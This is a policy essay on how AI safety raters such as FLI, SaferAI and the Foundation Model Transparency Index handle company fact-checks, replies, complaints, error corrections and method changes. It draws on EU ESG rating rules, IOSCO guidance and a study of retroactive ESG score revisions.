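A panel with no conflicts of interest can still grade a company on a wrong fact, and often only the company can spot the mistake. For the 2025 transparency index, Wan and colleagues gathered the evidence themselves on six companies that had not submitted reports, while an AI agent searched the same sources. For each company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had overlooked on an average of 13 of the 100 indicators. This was the index's third edition and the search had taken weeks, so a newer or smaller team would probably miss more.

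A rated company can point out factual errors during a fixed period before the rater issues its grade (a fact-check window), have its reply published with the grade (a right of reply), and complain afterwards. The company can also use each of these steps to argue for a better grade, so the rater has to decide in advance what a company may dispute.

### Giving notice

Article 15(12) of the European Union's ESG Ratings Regulation requires a fully authorised rater to notify a company, during the company's working hours, at least two full working days before rating it for the first time. Recital 12 excludes later updates from this duty.

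That limit is reasonable for an ESG rater that updates thousands of grades, but it would remove most of the benefit in AI safety. Mistral was the only company in FLI's Summer 2026 edition that was not in the previous one, so the EU rule would have required FLI to notify only Mistral. Yet FLI had just added indicators on safety incidents and military use for all nine companies. An AI safety rater should give notice before every edition.

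IOSCO also suggests that raters publish "terms of engagement" that tell companies when to expect questions and when they can review the results. Raters could also give each company a consistent contact person and send questionnaires already filled in with public information or the company's previous answers. One company told IOSCO that raters' analysts changed so often that briefing each new one took significant resources. FLI's survey stays much the same between editions, so FLI could send each company its previous answers and ask what has changed.

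The rater also has to make sure that someone reads the notice. If it sits unopened in a general press inbox, the rater will wrongly record a refusal. For the 2023 transparency index, Stanford CRFM wrote to leaders at each company. A rater could write to one senior person and one person who handles such requests, and send a reminder halfway through the window. IOSCO's tenth recommendation, addressed to the companies, includes naming a contact for raters.

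### What the company should see

Article 15(12) lets a company request the data behind its rating free of charge, including anything the rater has collected, estimated or computed about the company. IOSCO suggests telling the company the principal grounds for a rating before publication. A rater can share data before it grades the company but can share the grounds only after grading, so the two approaches lead to different procedures.

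The transparency index shows companies their draft scores. In 2023, Stanford CRFM sent each company its score on all 100 indicators, with a source and a justification for each. The company could see which facts had lost it points and whether the researchers had applied their criteria properly. This suits an index in which every indicator has a written test, because a company that wants the point has to show that it meets the test.

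It suits a panel of experts less well. A company that learns it is 0.02 short of a C+ will look for any change that would raise its score by that much. FLI would do better to show companies the evidence before the reviewers grade it, when there is no grade to bargain over. Reviewers can introduce new mistakes, so FLI could also send each company the factual statements and reviewer comments about it, without the grades, shortly before publication.

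The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) methodology doesn't mention either check. FLI sent out the grading sheets on the day it stopped collecting evidence, so companies had no time to check the final versions. The five companies that answered the survey could supply facts, but a survey doesn't show a company what the rater already believes about it. FLI's evidence covers alleged retaliation against employees, wrongful-death lawsuits and military contracts, and a misread court filing on any of these could do a company real damage.

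Some evidence should never go to the company. If an employee tells a rater in confidence about an ignored safety warning, even a paraphrase could identify the employee. IOSCO's sixth recommendation covers protecting non-public information that companies give to raters. Article 17(5) of the EU Regulation bars a rater's staff from passing on confidential information or using it for other purposes, such as trading.

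An AI safety rater can avoid most of the problem by grading only on evidence it can publish and treating confidential tips as leads. The same rule should apply to documents that companies share in confidence. FLI publishes the survey answers in full, so a company can't use the survey to raise its grade with claims that nobody else can read.

### How long the window should stay open

A company can read the evidence about it in two working days. FLI's grading sheets for nine companies take up about 85 pages, including the background on regulation, so each company would have fewer than ten pages to check. But two days is rarely enough time to find the engineer who knows whether a test took place before or after a model's release, especially if the request arrives in English at an office in China. Companies told IOSCO that tight deadlines were one reason they couldn't correct errors.

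Wan and colleagues gave companies one week for an initial response, and many of them followed up with long e-mail exchanges and video calls. The whole stage ran from August into September. For an index that comes out twice a year, five working days with a firm end seems about right. Applied to FLI's Summer 2026 edition, it would have looked like this:

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 3 June | FLI stops collecting evidence and sends each company the part about itself |
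| 10 June | deadline for corrections |
| 15 June | FLI decides on each correction and records its reasons |
| 16 June | reviewers receive the grading sheets |
| two working days before publication | companies check the factual statements and comments about them, without grades |

The reviewers would have started 13 days later than they did. A longer window might catch a few more errors, but the evidence would be older by the time anyone read the grades.

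Each company should see only its own part until publication. Otherwise some would spend the week attacking the evidence on their competitors, and a leak would expose all nine companies.

### What happened when companies could answer

Companies have been able to respond to their scores in all three editions of the transparency index, so it offers the best evidence on the effects of a response period.

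| Edition | Companies | Chance to respond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 10 rated | all 10 responded to their draft scores |
| 2024 | 19 contacted, 14 submitted reports | companies could contest individual scores, and checked the final reports |
| 2025 | 23 contacted, 7 submitted reports, 13 rated | all 13 received their draft scores, and later the final reports |

According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), a company contesting a score could disclose new information to justify a different one. In the 2025 edition, which also allowed this, companies clarified, corrected or otherwise updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by an average of 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, at 19 points. The final average score was 40.69, so the average before companies responded must have been about 31.

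An increase of nearly a third could mean that the draft scores contained many mistakes, or that companies published information in August that they hadn't published in June. Wan and colleagues do not separate the two. A rater should count them separately, because new disclosures are a success for an index meant to increase disclosure, while errors are a reason to improve the research.

A company has an incentive to report mistakes that lower its score, but not mistakes that raise it. Even if a rater's errors are balanced at the start, a fact-check window will therefore remove more of the unfavourable ones, and scores will drift upwards. The rater can counter this by rechecking a random sample of, say, ten findings that helped each company during the same week.

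In 2025, two members of the index team independently scored every indicator. They disagreed on 138 of the 1,300 scores, or about 11 per company, and settled each case by discussion. A rater could flag such scores in the material it sends to companies, because outside corrections are most likely to help there.

### Which disputes may change a grade

Recital 12 of the EU Regulation calls the company's right to verify its data a "pure fact-checking tool" and rules out any influence on the rating's method or outcome. The ban on influencing the outcome can't quite be taken literally, because correcting an important fact will often change the rating. Article 15(14) helps by allowing raters to change a rating only in accordance with their published methods. A company may therefore supply a fact but not ask for a different grade, and the rater may change the grade if its published method gives a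 different result once that fact is included.

The following example uses an invented rater and an invented company, Firm A. The rater scores four governance indicators from 0 to 4 and weighs them equally, and governance is one of six equally weighted domains. Firm A gets 4 for its legal structure, 0 for publishing a whistleblowing policy, 2 for board oversight and 1 for its record on retaliation:

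governance score = (4 + 0 + 2 + 1) ÷ 4 = 1.75

Its overall score is 1.95, which is a C- on FLI's scale. Firm A disputes three things.

| Dispute | Firm A's argument | Decision | Change in overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fact | its whistleblowing policy has been public since March | accept | +0.125 |
| Interpretation | it dismissed an engineer who had raised safety concerns as part of a general layoff, not in retaliation | add the missing fact; leave the judgement to the reviewers | none, unless the reviewers change the score |
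| Weight | legal structure should count double | refuse for this edition | none |

The rater can check the first claim by opening the policy and confirming its date in a web archive. Such a policy earns a 3 under the published criteria. The governance score rises to 2.5 and the overall score to about 2.08, so Firm A gets a C.

The dispute about the engineer is harder because it involves both a fact and an opinion. If 200 other people lost their jobs on the same day and the rater's evidence didn't mention it, the rater should add that. The reviewers should still judge whether the layoff was a pretext. Raising the score from 1 to 3 would add another 0.08 to Firm A's overall score, but the reviewers might reasonably decide that the firm used the layoff as an opportunity to get rid of a critic.

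Doubling the weight of legal structure would add 0.05 to Firm A's overall score. The argument for doubling it may be good, but the weight applies to every company, and the rater shouldn't change it because one company asked after seeing the evidence. The rater should consider the argument in the next review of its method.

If Firm A had published its policy on 8 June, during the fact-check window, it would probably have received the point in the transparency index. A safety rating with a cut-off date should leave the grade unchanged and mention the new policy in a note. Otherwise, companies that can publish quickly would gain an advantage over companies that finished their policies a week too late to count.

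FLI couldn't calculate the effect of a correction in this way, because its reviewers give one letter grade for a whole domain. If someone found a mistake after grading, FLI would have to send the corrected fact to everyone who graded that domain and ask whether it changed their grade. It shouldn't tell them how close the company is to the next letter grade.

### Scoring silence

A company may publish nothing on a subject, ignore a rater's survey, or fail to reply during the fact-check window. Raters should treat these three cases differently.

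A rater can fairly deduct points when a company doesn't publish something, if the rater has announced in advance that it will. Companies told IOSCO that some ESG raters had not done so, and suggested that questionnaires leave room to explain why an answer was missing. Wan and colleagues partly allow for such explanations. A company that doesn't have the information, for example because another firm's data centre holds the figures on energy use, can earn the point by saying so and naming the firm that does. It can generally also earn the point if a contract forbids disclosure and it explains the obligation.

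Ignoring a survey is weaker evidence of poor safety. Among the companies that declined to take part in the 2025 transparency index, one said it did not consider itself an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that serve businesses, and a third said it was too busy. Some of these may be excuses, but none is much evidence of how a company tests its models.

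FLI's indicator for survey participation sounds minor, but xAI missed a D- by only 0.05, with a score of 0.65. If reviewers weighed the ten Information Sharing indicators equally and gave xAI nothing for participation, full credit for answering would have added:

4.0 ÷ 10 ÷ 6 = about 0.07

xAI would then have scored about 0.72 and passed. The reviewers may have used quite different weights, but on these assumptions xAI failed the index because it didn't return a questionnaire.

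Cumming (2025) reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five companies had answered the survey for the Winter edition. Five also answered in the summer, but xAI, which had answered in the winter, did not. Its grade fell from a D to an F. Its conduct may have got worse, and FLI's reviewers had many criticisms of it, but readers can't tell how much of the fall came from the missing answers.

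This is another reason for raters to report which companies answered but not give them points for answering. Raters should also search harder for public evidence on companies that don't answer, as the transparency index team did with its AI agent.

Not replying to a fact-check should never affect a company's grade. The company may have found no errors, or its lawyers may have advised it to say nothing. The rater can record when it sent the evidence and that it received no reply, but it shouldn't describe the evidence as "confirmed by the company".

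### Publishing the company's reply

Companies often reply through the press. SaferAI's July 2025 ratings put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind, which had scored twice as high as Meta the previous October. Google DeepMind told TIME that the report did not account for all of the company's safety efforts, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

Google DeepMind's reply was correct, but it doesn't show that any score was wrong, because SaferAI grades only the published frameworks. If the reply had appeared beside the rating, SaferAI could have answered it in one sentence, and readers would have better understood what the rating measures. Stelling and colleagues publish the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so a company that disagrees with SaferAI can be much more specific than Google DeepMind was.

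Publishing companies' replies gives them free space for public relations, and a hurried reader can mistake a confident denial for a refutation. Without replies, though, readers see only the accusation. The Future of Life Institute's Summer edition reports that Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny US allegations of military ties, which is a basic form of reply. But the companies had already made those denials in public, and a company can't use a survey it answered in the spring to respond to a reviewer's comment written in June.

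A limit of about 200 words per company would keep replies readable. The rater should ask each company to name the indicator or passage it disputes. The rater should then publish the reply unedited, adding a short response where a claim is false, but should refuse to publish personal data or attacks on named employees. The reply should stay with that edition permanently, because a company's explanation in 2026 may help anyone checking what it did in 2027.

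### Complaints after publication

Article 19 of the European Union's Regulation requires authorised ESG raters to publish a complaints procedure and contact details. Rated companies and users of ratings can complain about errors in the data or its sources, the way the rater applied its method, and whether the rating is representative of the company. Google DeepMind's objection to SaferAI would fit under the last of these.

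People who worked on a rating must not investigate a complaint about it. The rater has to tell the complainant the outcome within a reasonable time, but Article 19 doesn't require it to tell the public. An AI safety rater should publish at least a short summary, since its readers rely on the grade too.

A small non-profit could keep the investigation independent by giving it to somebody who did not work on the rating. FLI has more than 35 full-time staff and could choose somebody outside the index team. An organisation where everybody worked on the rating would have to use either a board member who took no part or an outsider, such as a retired auditor or an academic, paid by the hour.

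Two raters could also handle each other's complaints, which would cost almost nothing. But FLI and SaferAI would be a poor match for complaints about safety frameworks, because they share evidence on that subject. A one-person rater has to ask an outsider. If it stops work, as AI Lab Watch did in September 2025, it should tell companies whether anyone still corrects the old scores.

People outside the rated company notice errors too. Article 20 requires raters to have procedures for handling "reasoned concerns" from stakeholders who give their names and positions. The rater must try to reply within 30 working days, although small raters are exempt from that target. Outsiders are especially useful because they will report mistakes that favour a company, which the company itself won't report.

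Requiring people to give their names makes sense for an ESG rater that wants to discourage frivolous complaints, but in AI safety it could deter the employees who know most. A rater can accept anonymous concerns that point to a document or event it can verify independently, and ignore the rest.

### Correcting errors in public

Even careful reports contain errors. The 2025 transparency index mentions ten companies that did not take part but names only nine. FLI's Summer 2026 report introduces "eight companies" and lists nine. It also describes a survey of 35 questions, but the section totals in its table of contents add up to 34. These errors do no harm, but a wrong grade could, so a rater's response to an error should depend on its consequences.

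| Consequence | Example | What the rater does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No company affected | "eight companies" followed by nine names | corrects the text and logs the change |
| Readers misled, scores unaffected | OpenAI has a C in FLI's table and a C+ in the text | also adds a dated note beside the passage and informs the company |
| A score changes, but no grade or rank | a wrong fact worth 0.01 | also publishes the old and new scores |
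| A grade or rank changes | a wrong fact that takes a company across a cut-off | also puts a notice at the top of the results and informs every company affected and the publications that repeated the grade |

An errata log is a public, dated list of errors found after publication and what the rater did about each. Here are two entries FLI could have written. The errors are real, but the dates and version numbers are invented.

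| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported | 14 July 2026, by a reader | 15 July 2026, by a reader |
| Place | executive summary, methodology | results, overall rankings |
| Original | "eight companies" | OpenAI: C+, 2.28 |
| Correction | nine companies | OpenAI: C, 2.28 |
| Probable cause | wording kept from the Winter edition, which covered eight | grade kept from the Winter edition |
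| Effect on scores | none | none; the results table was correct |
| Action | corrected in version 1.1 on 16 July | corrected in version 1.1 on 16 July; note added beside the results; OpenAI informed |

Each entry would take a few minutes to write. The rater should also keep the original file online, so that a reader who finds a C+ quoted in an old article can see where it came from.

A rater may be tempted to replace the PDF without a note, especially if the mistake is embarrassing, and will then look as if it has something to hide when somebody compares the two files. Companies complained to IOSCO that corrections made after publication had little effect, and a correction made without a note has even less.

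Errors can spread between ratings and between editions. If SaferAI corrects a fact about a company's framework, it should tell FLI, which may have given the same fact to its reviewers. If FLI corrects a grade in one edition, it also has to check the trend arrows in the next. The corrections log should include only errors. If a rater changes how it scores an indicator, that is a change of method, and recording it as a correction would suggest that the old score was a mistake.

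### Lobbying, delay, leaks and policy staff

The main objection to letting companies check facts and seek corrections is that it invites lobbying. IOSCO itself warns that contact between raters and companies before publication can create conflicts of interest. The risk is greatest when a company knows its grade, talks to the people who set it, and leaves no record. A rater can remove all three conditions by showing evidence without grades, routing contact through one person who doesn't grade, and accepting corrections only in writing. It can then publish every request along with its decision. Wan and colleagues believe their calls and e-mails increased trust, which is plausible, but outsiders can't check what anyone said on a call.

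Delay is easier to prevent. A company gains nothing by stalling if the deadline is fixed and the rater publishes with or without its reply. The rater should grant extensions only to everyone at once. If the rater can't settle a serious dispute in time, it needn't delay the other eight companies' grades, because it can mark the finding as disputed and leave it out of the grade until it has checked. Similarly, one ESG rater told IOSCO that when a company's reports contradict one another, it disregards the information until the company has cleared up the doubt.

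A company could also leak the material or prepare a press campaign against it. There isn't much to leak if the evidence is already public and contains no grades, and a company that announces a rebuttal before publication mostly draws attention to the rating.

The fourth objection, that reply rights favour companies with policy staff, is largely correct. All seven companies that submitted reports for the 2025 transparency index had done so before. Most companies scored between 26 and 46, and the average gain during the response stage was large enough that a company with no one to reply could lose several places.

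The rater can reduce large companies' advantage in the fact-check but probably can't eliminate it. It can send a short form that asks only whether each fact is right, accept answers in the company's own language, and avoid meetings, which favor companies with staff to attend them. It can also use the time it saves to search again for information about the companies that didn't reply. Abolishing the fact-check wouldn't remove the advantage either, because large companies would still get corrections by phoning someone they know at the rater.

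### Signs that the duty is met

Most of these can be checked from the rater's website in half an hour:

- The report gives the date on which each company received its evidence, how long it had, and whether it replied.
- The rater publishes how many corrections it accepted and refused, with reasons. Some of the accepted ones should have lowered a grade. If corrections only ever help companies, the rater is relying on the companies to find them.
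- Its method explains what happens to a company that publishes nothing or ignores the survey.
- Replies appear beside the grades, and companies that sent none are listed without comment.
- Complaints go to a named person who didn't work on the rating.
- There is an errata log, and it has entries. A rater that has published several reports of more than 100 pages and admits to no errors has probably not been looking.

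A reader can also report a small mistake, such as a wrong total, and see how long it takes to appear in the log.

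## Changing the method without losing comparison over time

Corrections explain only a few of the changes in a company's score. Most changes come with a new edition, when the rater has fresh evidence and often a different method. A change of method can raise or lower a company's score even if the company has done nothing differently.

The Future of Life Institute has changed its index in every edition. The four editions have covered six, seven, eight and nine companies, with panels of seven, six, eight and seven reviewers. The last three used 34, 35 and 37 indicators.

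Most of these changes had good reasons. Developers that once banned military uses of their models now seek defence contracts, so an index that ignored the subject would have looked out of date by 2026. FLI dropped two robustness tests, by the UK's AI Safety Institute and Cisco, from the Winter 2025 edition because they were one-off exercises with no protocol for testing newer models. Laws also make indicators obsolete. Once every large developer has to publish a safety framework, awarding a point for publishing one no longer separates the careful companies from the rest.

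Grading can become stricter even when an indicator's wording stays the same. Reviewers who thought a company's tests were adequate for its 2024 models may expect much more of the tests for a newer model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself.

Adding a company can also change the other companies' scores if the rater grades them relative to one another. A very weak addition would raise them. FLI grades against absolute standards, so adding Mistral in the Summer 2026 edition shouldn't have changed the other eight companies' grades.

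### What ESG raters owe when they change a method

In its second recommendation, IOSCO suggests that raters regularly review their methods and communicate both the changes and their potential effects on ratings. It also suggests that raters keep ratings up to date unless they disclose that the ratings describe a single point in time. FLI's grades describe a single point in time, and stating the evidence cut-off date beside the table would stop readers from treating a June grade as a December one.

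The European Union turned these suggestions into several separate duties, and its lighter regime for small raters keeps only some of them:

| Provision | Duty | Small raters in the light regime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 15(8) | review the method continuously, and at least once a year | exempt |
| Article 15(14) | change ratings only in accordance with the published method | exempt |
| Article 18 | keep records for at least five years, in a form that allows others to replicate and fully understand a rating | exempt |
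| Annex III, point 1(a) | publish an overview of the method and of changes to it | bound |
| Annex III, point 2(a)(vi) | explain when a material change in method, assumptions or data sources has moved a grade | bound |

The explanation in point 2(a)(vi) is the most useful of these for readers. The rater has to give the reasons for the change and its implications for the particular rating, so a general note that "the method has evolved" wouldn't be enough. The duty doesn't clearly require the rater to quantify those implications, but an AI safety rater should publish a number with its explanation.

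Article 15(14) prevents a rater from changing a grade first and finding a rule to justify it later. For an AI safety index, this means publishing a new method no later than the first grades that depend on it, and preferably before collecting the evidence. For example, if FLI had announced its indicators on incidents and military use with the survey on 20 April, companies would have had six weeks to point FLI to the relevant policies.

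Replicating a rating, as Article 18 requires, is harder for a panel than for a checklist because nobody can rerun seven people's judgement. But FLI can store exactly what the reviewers saw, the instructions they received, the grades they gave and the calculation that followed. It should save copies of web pages as well as links, because companies rewrite their policies and withdraw their models. FLI already does this in one case, for the leaderboard it used to choose companies. Keeping these records for five years would cover ten editions, and since storage costs almost nothing, there is no good reason to delete them after that.

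### From the announcement to the restated score

A rater that changes its method should first list every change, the reason for it and the grades it could affect. The list should include changes in who grades and where the evidence comes from, since these can move a score as easily as a new indicator can.

A rater needs separate version numbers for its method and its report, because fixing a typo produces a new report but not a new method. The method gets a new whole number whenever a change could alter a grade, and a new decimal when the rater only clarifies the wording. Readers can't tell from the edition name "Summer 2026" whether its scores are comparable with those of Winter 2025.

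Raters should keep the old method, evidence and scores online at a fixed address. Without them, nobody can calculate a restated score, which is an earlier score recalculated under a newer method for comparison. Raters should publish the restated score beside the original, never in place of it.

FLI's reports contain most of what a change log for the Summer 2026 edition would need, but the information is scattered over several sections. Put together, it looks like this:

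| Change since Winter 2025 | Reason FLI gives | Could it move a grade? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two indicators added to Current Harms: incidents and military use | to track real-world harm and high-stakes uses | yes |
| Robert Trager joined the panel; Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left | none for the departures | yes, in every domain they graded |
| The survey asks about each outside tester's ties to the company | to assess testers' independence separately | yes, in Risk Assessment |
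| Reviewers receive summaries of US state laws | to show what the law expects | possibly |
| Mistral added | capability, investment and region | no, though ranks can change |
| The rule that at least three reviewers must grade a domain no longer appears | none | yes, if FLI dropped the rule |

The change in the last row is easy to miss. In the Winter edition, the Future of Life Institute averaged the grades in a domain "provided at least three panelists submitted an assessment". The corresponding sentence in the Summer edition omits that condition. FLI may still apply the rule, but readers should know how many grades each average includes, because an average of two is much less reliable than an average of five.

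A log would also have revealed a small discrepancy in the Winter edition's indicator count. FLI says it kept 32 of the previous 34 indicators, adopted a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety and added three indicators on voluntary commitments. That makes 36, but the edition has 35. FLI may have merged some indicators or counted them differently, and a side-by-side list of the old and new indicators would explain the difference.

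### Why did OpenAI lose its C+?

The obvious suspect in OpenAI's 0.03-point drop is the Current Harms domain, which grew from seven indicators to nine. But OpenAI's grade there went up:

| Domain | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Same indicators? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk Assessment | B | C+ | yes |
| Current Harms | C- | C | no, two added |
| Safety Frameworks | C+ | C+ | yes |
| Existential Safety | D | D+ | yes |
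| Governance & Accountability | C+ | C | yes |
| Information Sharing | B | B- | yes |

Readers can go a little further by removing Current Harms from both editions. If each letter covers the range up to the next one, as it seems to, the average of the other five domains was:

Winter 2025: between (13.86 − 2.0) ÷ 5 = 2.37 and (13.86 − 1.7) ÷ 5 = 2.43

Summer 2026: between (13.68 − 2.3) ÷ 5 = 2.28 and (13.68 − 2.0) ÷ 5 = 2.34

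Here 13.86 and 13.68 are the overall scores, 2.31 and 2.28, multiplied by six. Allowing for rounding, OpenAI lost between 0.02 and 0.17 points across the five domains whose indicators stayed the same, so the new indicators can't have caused that loss.

The two new indicators could still have kept OpenAI from getting a C+. It was 0.02 short overall, which it could have made up with about 0.12 more in Current Harms. If the reviewers weighed all nine indicators equally, and OpenAI did about half a grade point worse on the two new ones than on the other seven, the new ones lowered its domain score by roughly that much. It is quite plausible that OpenAI did worse on them, because reviewers brought up the lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, whose family alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. So OpenAI's Current Harms grade may have risen by less than it would have under the old method,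 and the difference may have decided its overall letter grade.

The change of reviewers could matter just as much, since one stricter grader in a single small domain can lower a company's score by more than the 0.03 that OpenAI lost.

Of the eight companies that appear in both editions, seven scored lower in the summer and only Meta scored higher, with an average change of −0.16. Risk Assessment grades fell for six of the eight, although the six indicators behind those grades were the same. Z.ai's fell from a D+ to an F in about seven months. Companies may have tested less or published less about their newer models, or the panel may have become stricter. The published letter grades are compatible with either explanation or both.

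Some of the movement may reflect a change in what reviewers knew rather than in the method or the companies' conduct. In its revised survey, FLI asked about testers' ties to the companies, and reviewers then criticised the independence of outside testing at OpenAI and Google DeepMind because the companies offer testers payment. If OpenAI had the same arrangements in 2025, only the reviewers' knowledge changed. This may explain very little of the movement, since reviewers had already doubted testers' independence in the winter, but a company can still lose points by answering a better question honestly.

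Readers can fairly conclude that a slightly different panel rated OpenAI slightly lower, but nobody outside the Future of Life Institute (FLI) can say why. FLI still prints a downward arrow beside the grade and presents the index as a way to track how each company's practices evolve.

FLI could already narrow the possibilities by averaging only the grades of the six reviewers who served on both panels, in domains that the same people graded both times. This would remove the effect of the three reviewers who joined or left. To keep Trager's grades confidential, FLI could report only whether any company's letter grade or rank would differ.

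To account for the new indicators, FLI only needed to ask reviewers for two letter grades per company in Current Harms, one based on the seven old indicators and one on all nine. With eight continuing companies and at most seven reviewers, this would have added no more than 56 grades. FLI can't calculate the missing grades now because the reviewers never graded the indicators separately.

### Splitting a change into method and conduct

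A rater that scores each indicator can make better comparisons over time. In an invented example, a rater grades Firm E in the spring on benchmark results and user privacy, weighted equally, on a scale from 0 to 4. In the autumn, it adds military use as a third indicator with the same weight, and uses the spring evidence to score military use for the spring too.

| Indicator | Spring | Autumn |
| --- | --- | --- |
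| Benchmark results | 2 | 3 |
| User privacy | 2 | 2 |
| Military use (new) | 3 | 0 |

Between the two editions, Firm E improved its models' safety and signed a weapons contract without any safeguards. Each method can be applied to each set of evidence, which gives four scores:

| | Spring evidence | Autumn evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old method | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| New method | 2.33 | 1.67 |

The rater publishes 2.00 in the spring and 1.67 in the autumn, a fall of 0.33. To find out how much of this comes from the method, it has to change one thing at a time, and the answer depends on which it changes first:

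| Order of calculation | Method part | Conduct part | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method first, then evidence | +0.33 | −0.67 | −0.33 |
| Evidence first, then method | −0.83 | +0.50 | −0.33 |

In the top row, the new method helped Firm E and its conduct got worse, while in the bottom row the new method hurt it and its conduct improved. The arithmetic is right in both. The rows differ because the new method counts the weapons contract and the old one ignores it, so Firm E's conduct got worse by the new method and improved by the old one.

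A common solution is to average the two orders. This gives −0.25 for the method and −0.08 for conduct, which add up to the total. But those figures suggest that Firm E barely changed, when it changed a lot in opposite directions. It's better to publish the table with all four scores. If a rater has room for only one comparison, it should apply the new method to both sets of evidence and say so, since that is the method it now considers best. Firm E's score then falls from 2.33 to 1.67.

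This calculation also counts everything the rater has learned since the last edition as conduct. If Firm E had signed the contract before the spring and the rater only found out in the autumn, the spring score for military use should have been lower. The rater should flag such cases, or it will report old behaviour as a recent decline.

### When a rater rewrites its old scores

Restating scores can also go badly wrong. The best-documented case is Refinitiv, a large ESG rater whose data appear in more than 1,500 academic articles. *Is History Repeating Itself?* (Berg, Fabisik and Sautner, 2021) compares two downloads of Refinitiv's scores for 2011 to 2017, one from September 2018 and the other from September 2020. The comparison covers almost 30,000 pairs of scores, each pair for the same company and year.

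The median overall score was 18% lower in the later download. Environmental scores fell by 44%, social scores by 16% and governance scores by 7%. Only 70% of the scores in the top tenth of the first download were still in the top tenth of the second, so by 2020 many of the companies rated "best" for a year such as 2014 were different.

Much of this followed from a new method that Refinitiv introduced in April 2020 and also applied to old scores. The new method weighted indicators differently by industry and gave companies 0 instead of 0.5 when they didn't report on certain yes-or-no questions. Both changes are defensible, and Refinitiv announced them publicly, though nine days after they took effect.

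The changes mattered for research using the scores. Companies with higher environmental and social scores had no better stock returns afterwards in the original data, but in the rewritten data their returns were higher by almost one percentage point a year for a typical difference in scores (one standard deviation). No investor could have earned that extra return by following the ratings, because the rewritten scores did not exist at the time.

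Berg and colleagues found that the rewriting continued without announcement. They downloaded the data again on 9 February and 23 March 2021, and 86% of the historical scores had changed between those dates. Only 6% had any change in the underlying data, so most of the changes came from how Refinitiv combined the data. These later changes were mostly small, and at least 98% of the companies in each top group stayed there. Over about six months, though, the overlap in the top tenth for overall scores fell to about 95%.

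The study attributes the changes to Refinitiv's incentive to make its scores look better at predicting returns, since investors choose raters partly on that basis. After the method change, companies whose shares had done well in a given year tended to get better environmental and social scores for that year. This is suggestive, but it could have a more innocent explanation, because successful companies may report more and the new method penalized companies for not reporting. The evidence that the scores changed is much stronger than the evidence about the motive.

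Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?* reports that a Refinitiv spokesperson rejected the allegation of unannounced retroactive changes. Refinitiv had told customers in March 2020 that it would freeze scores after about three years, and in February 2021 it extended the period in which it could change them to five. Yet scores from as far back as 2011 kept changing. In January 2021 Refinitiv began to offer data as they had stood at earlier dates, but customers who wanted the original scores had to pay for an additional subscription.

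MIT Sloan (2022) quotes Berg's rule that the data for a past date should stay the same unless there is a documented reason to change them. An AI safety rater should keep the original data even when it has a good reason to change them.

Non-profit raters don't try to predict returns, but they can face a similar temptation. A rater that tells donors its index makes companies safer would benefit if its early scores looked lower, because companies would then seem to have improved more. Restating those scores under a stricter method would have this effect, perhaps without anyone intending it. If the original scores remain online, readers can see how much of the improvement came from the restatement.

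### What the raters' archives contain

FLI keeps its old editions online. The Winter 2025 page still has the scores, the report, a short description of the method and links to the two previous editions, and a banner links to the latest one. The archive is decent but has no change log.

FLI announced the Winter report on 2 December 2025, but the file on its website is dated 13 December. The later date doesn't show that anyone altered the report, because organisations often upload the same file again for technical reasons. The title page gives only the month, and the edition's web page has no revision note. A version number and a line saying "no changes since publication" would clear this up.

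The other raters differ a good deal in how easily readers can follow them over time:

- Readers can't convert SaferAI's early scores out of five into its current percentages, because a 2 out of 5 isn't equivalent to 40% if the criteria have changed as well. SaferAI also updates its ratings between publications. The research paper by Stelling and colleagues fixes one set of scores permanently and is the best starting point for any comparison.
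- AI Lab Watch has a simpler record because it stopped, and an archived copy preserves its scores from July 2025. The stop does affect FLI, which has to add newer papers to AI Lab Watch's research tracker itself. A growing share of that evidence therefore comes from FLI's own search, which is a change of data source even though the indicator has kept its name.
- The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives its editions separate, dated pages and keeps its full specifications on GitHub, a platform that records each change to a file. Its indicators stayed the same between 2023 and 2024, so the rise in the average between those editions couldn't come from new questions. In 2025 the average fell by about 17 points, but with revised indicators and a different mix of companies, so it would be wrong to blame the whole fall on companies becoming more secretive.

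The transparency index has the best record of the three, mostly because it comes out in separate editions with a score for every indicator. SaferAI's scores are just as detailed, and a dated copy of each update would make its record equally good.

### Stability against improvement, and what restating costs

Leaving a method alone preserves the trend, which is often more informative than a single grade. Readers may disagree about whether a company deserves a C, but if it drops to a D under the same questions and the same graders, something at the company has probably changed. Frequent changes to the method lose this information, make it easier for a rater to explain away a result it doesn't like, and let companies blame every bad grade on the new method.

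On the other hand, a method that stays the same gets worse over time. Companies learn what it rewards, benchmarks stop separating strong models from weak ones, and new dangers go ungraded. Comparable scores aren't worth much if they measure the wrong things. Because AI changes so quickly, this is probably a bigger problem than losing comparability, so raters should keep changing their methods, but less often and more visibly.

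Article 15(8) suggests a reasonable schedule. An index published twice a year could review its method once a year and change it only in, say, the summer edition. Each winter edition would then be comparable with the summer edition before it, at least in its indicators.

A rater can also try out a new indicator for one edition by reporting the findings without counting them in the grade. This would give the rater a baseline and companies advance notice. But a serious problem would then have no effect on the grade for half a year. FLI would have found it awkward to describe companies' military work in detail in July 2026 and then ignore it when grading. For urgent subjects, it makes more sense to count the indicator immediately and also publish the score without it.

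How much work a restated score takes depends on what has changed:

| Change | What the rater has to do |
| --- | --- |
| New weights | recalculate in a spreadsheet |
| Indicator removed | recalculate, if it kept scores for each indicator |
| Indicator added | find evidence for the earlier date and score it |
| Different reviewers | average the people who graded both editions |
| Stricter standard for the same indicator | grade the old evidence again |

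SaferAI could reweight its criteria in minutes. Adding three criteria would require 36 new judgements across twelve frameworks, but SaferAI already has the documents. Restating the Winter edition would be harder for a panel like FLI's, because it would mean collecting old evidence on two indicators for eight companies and then persuading busy professors to grade it. Asking the panel for the extra letter grades on the new evidence would take much less work and answer nearly the same question.

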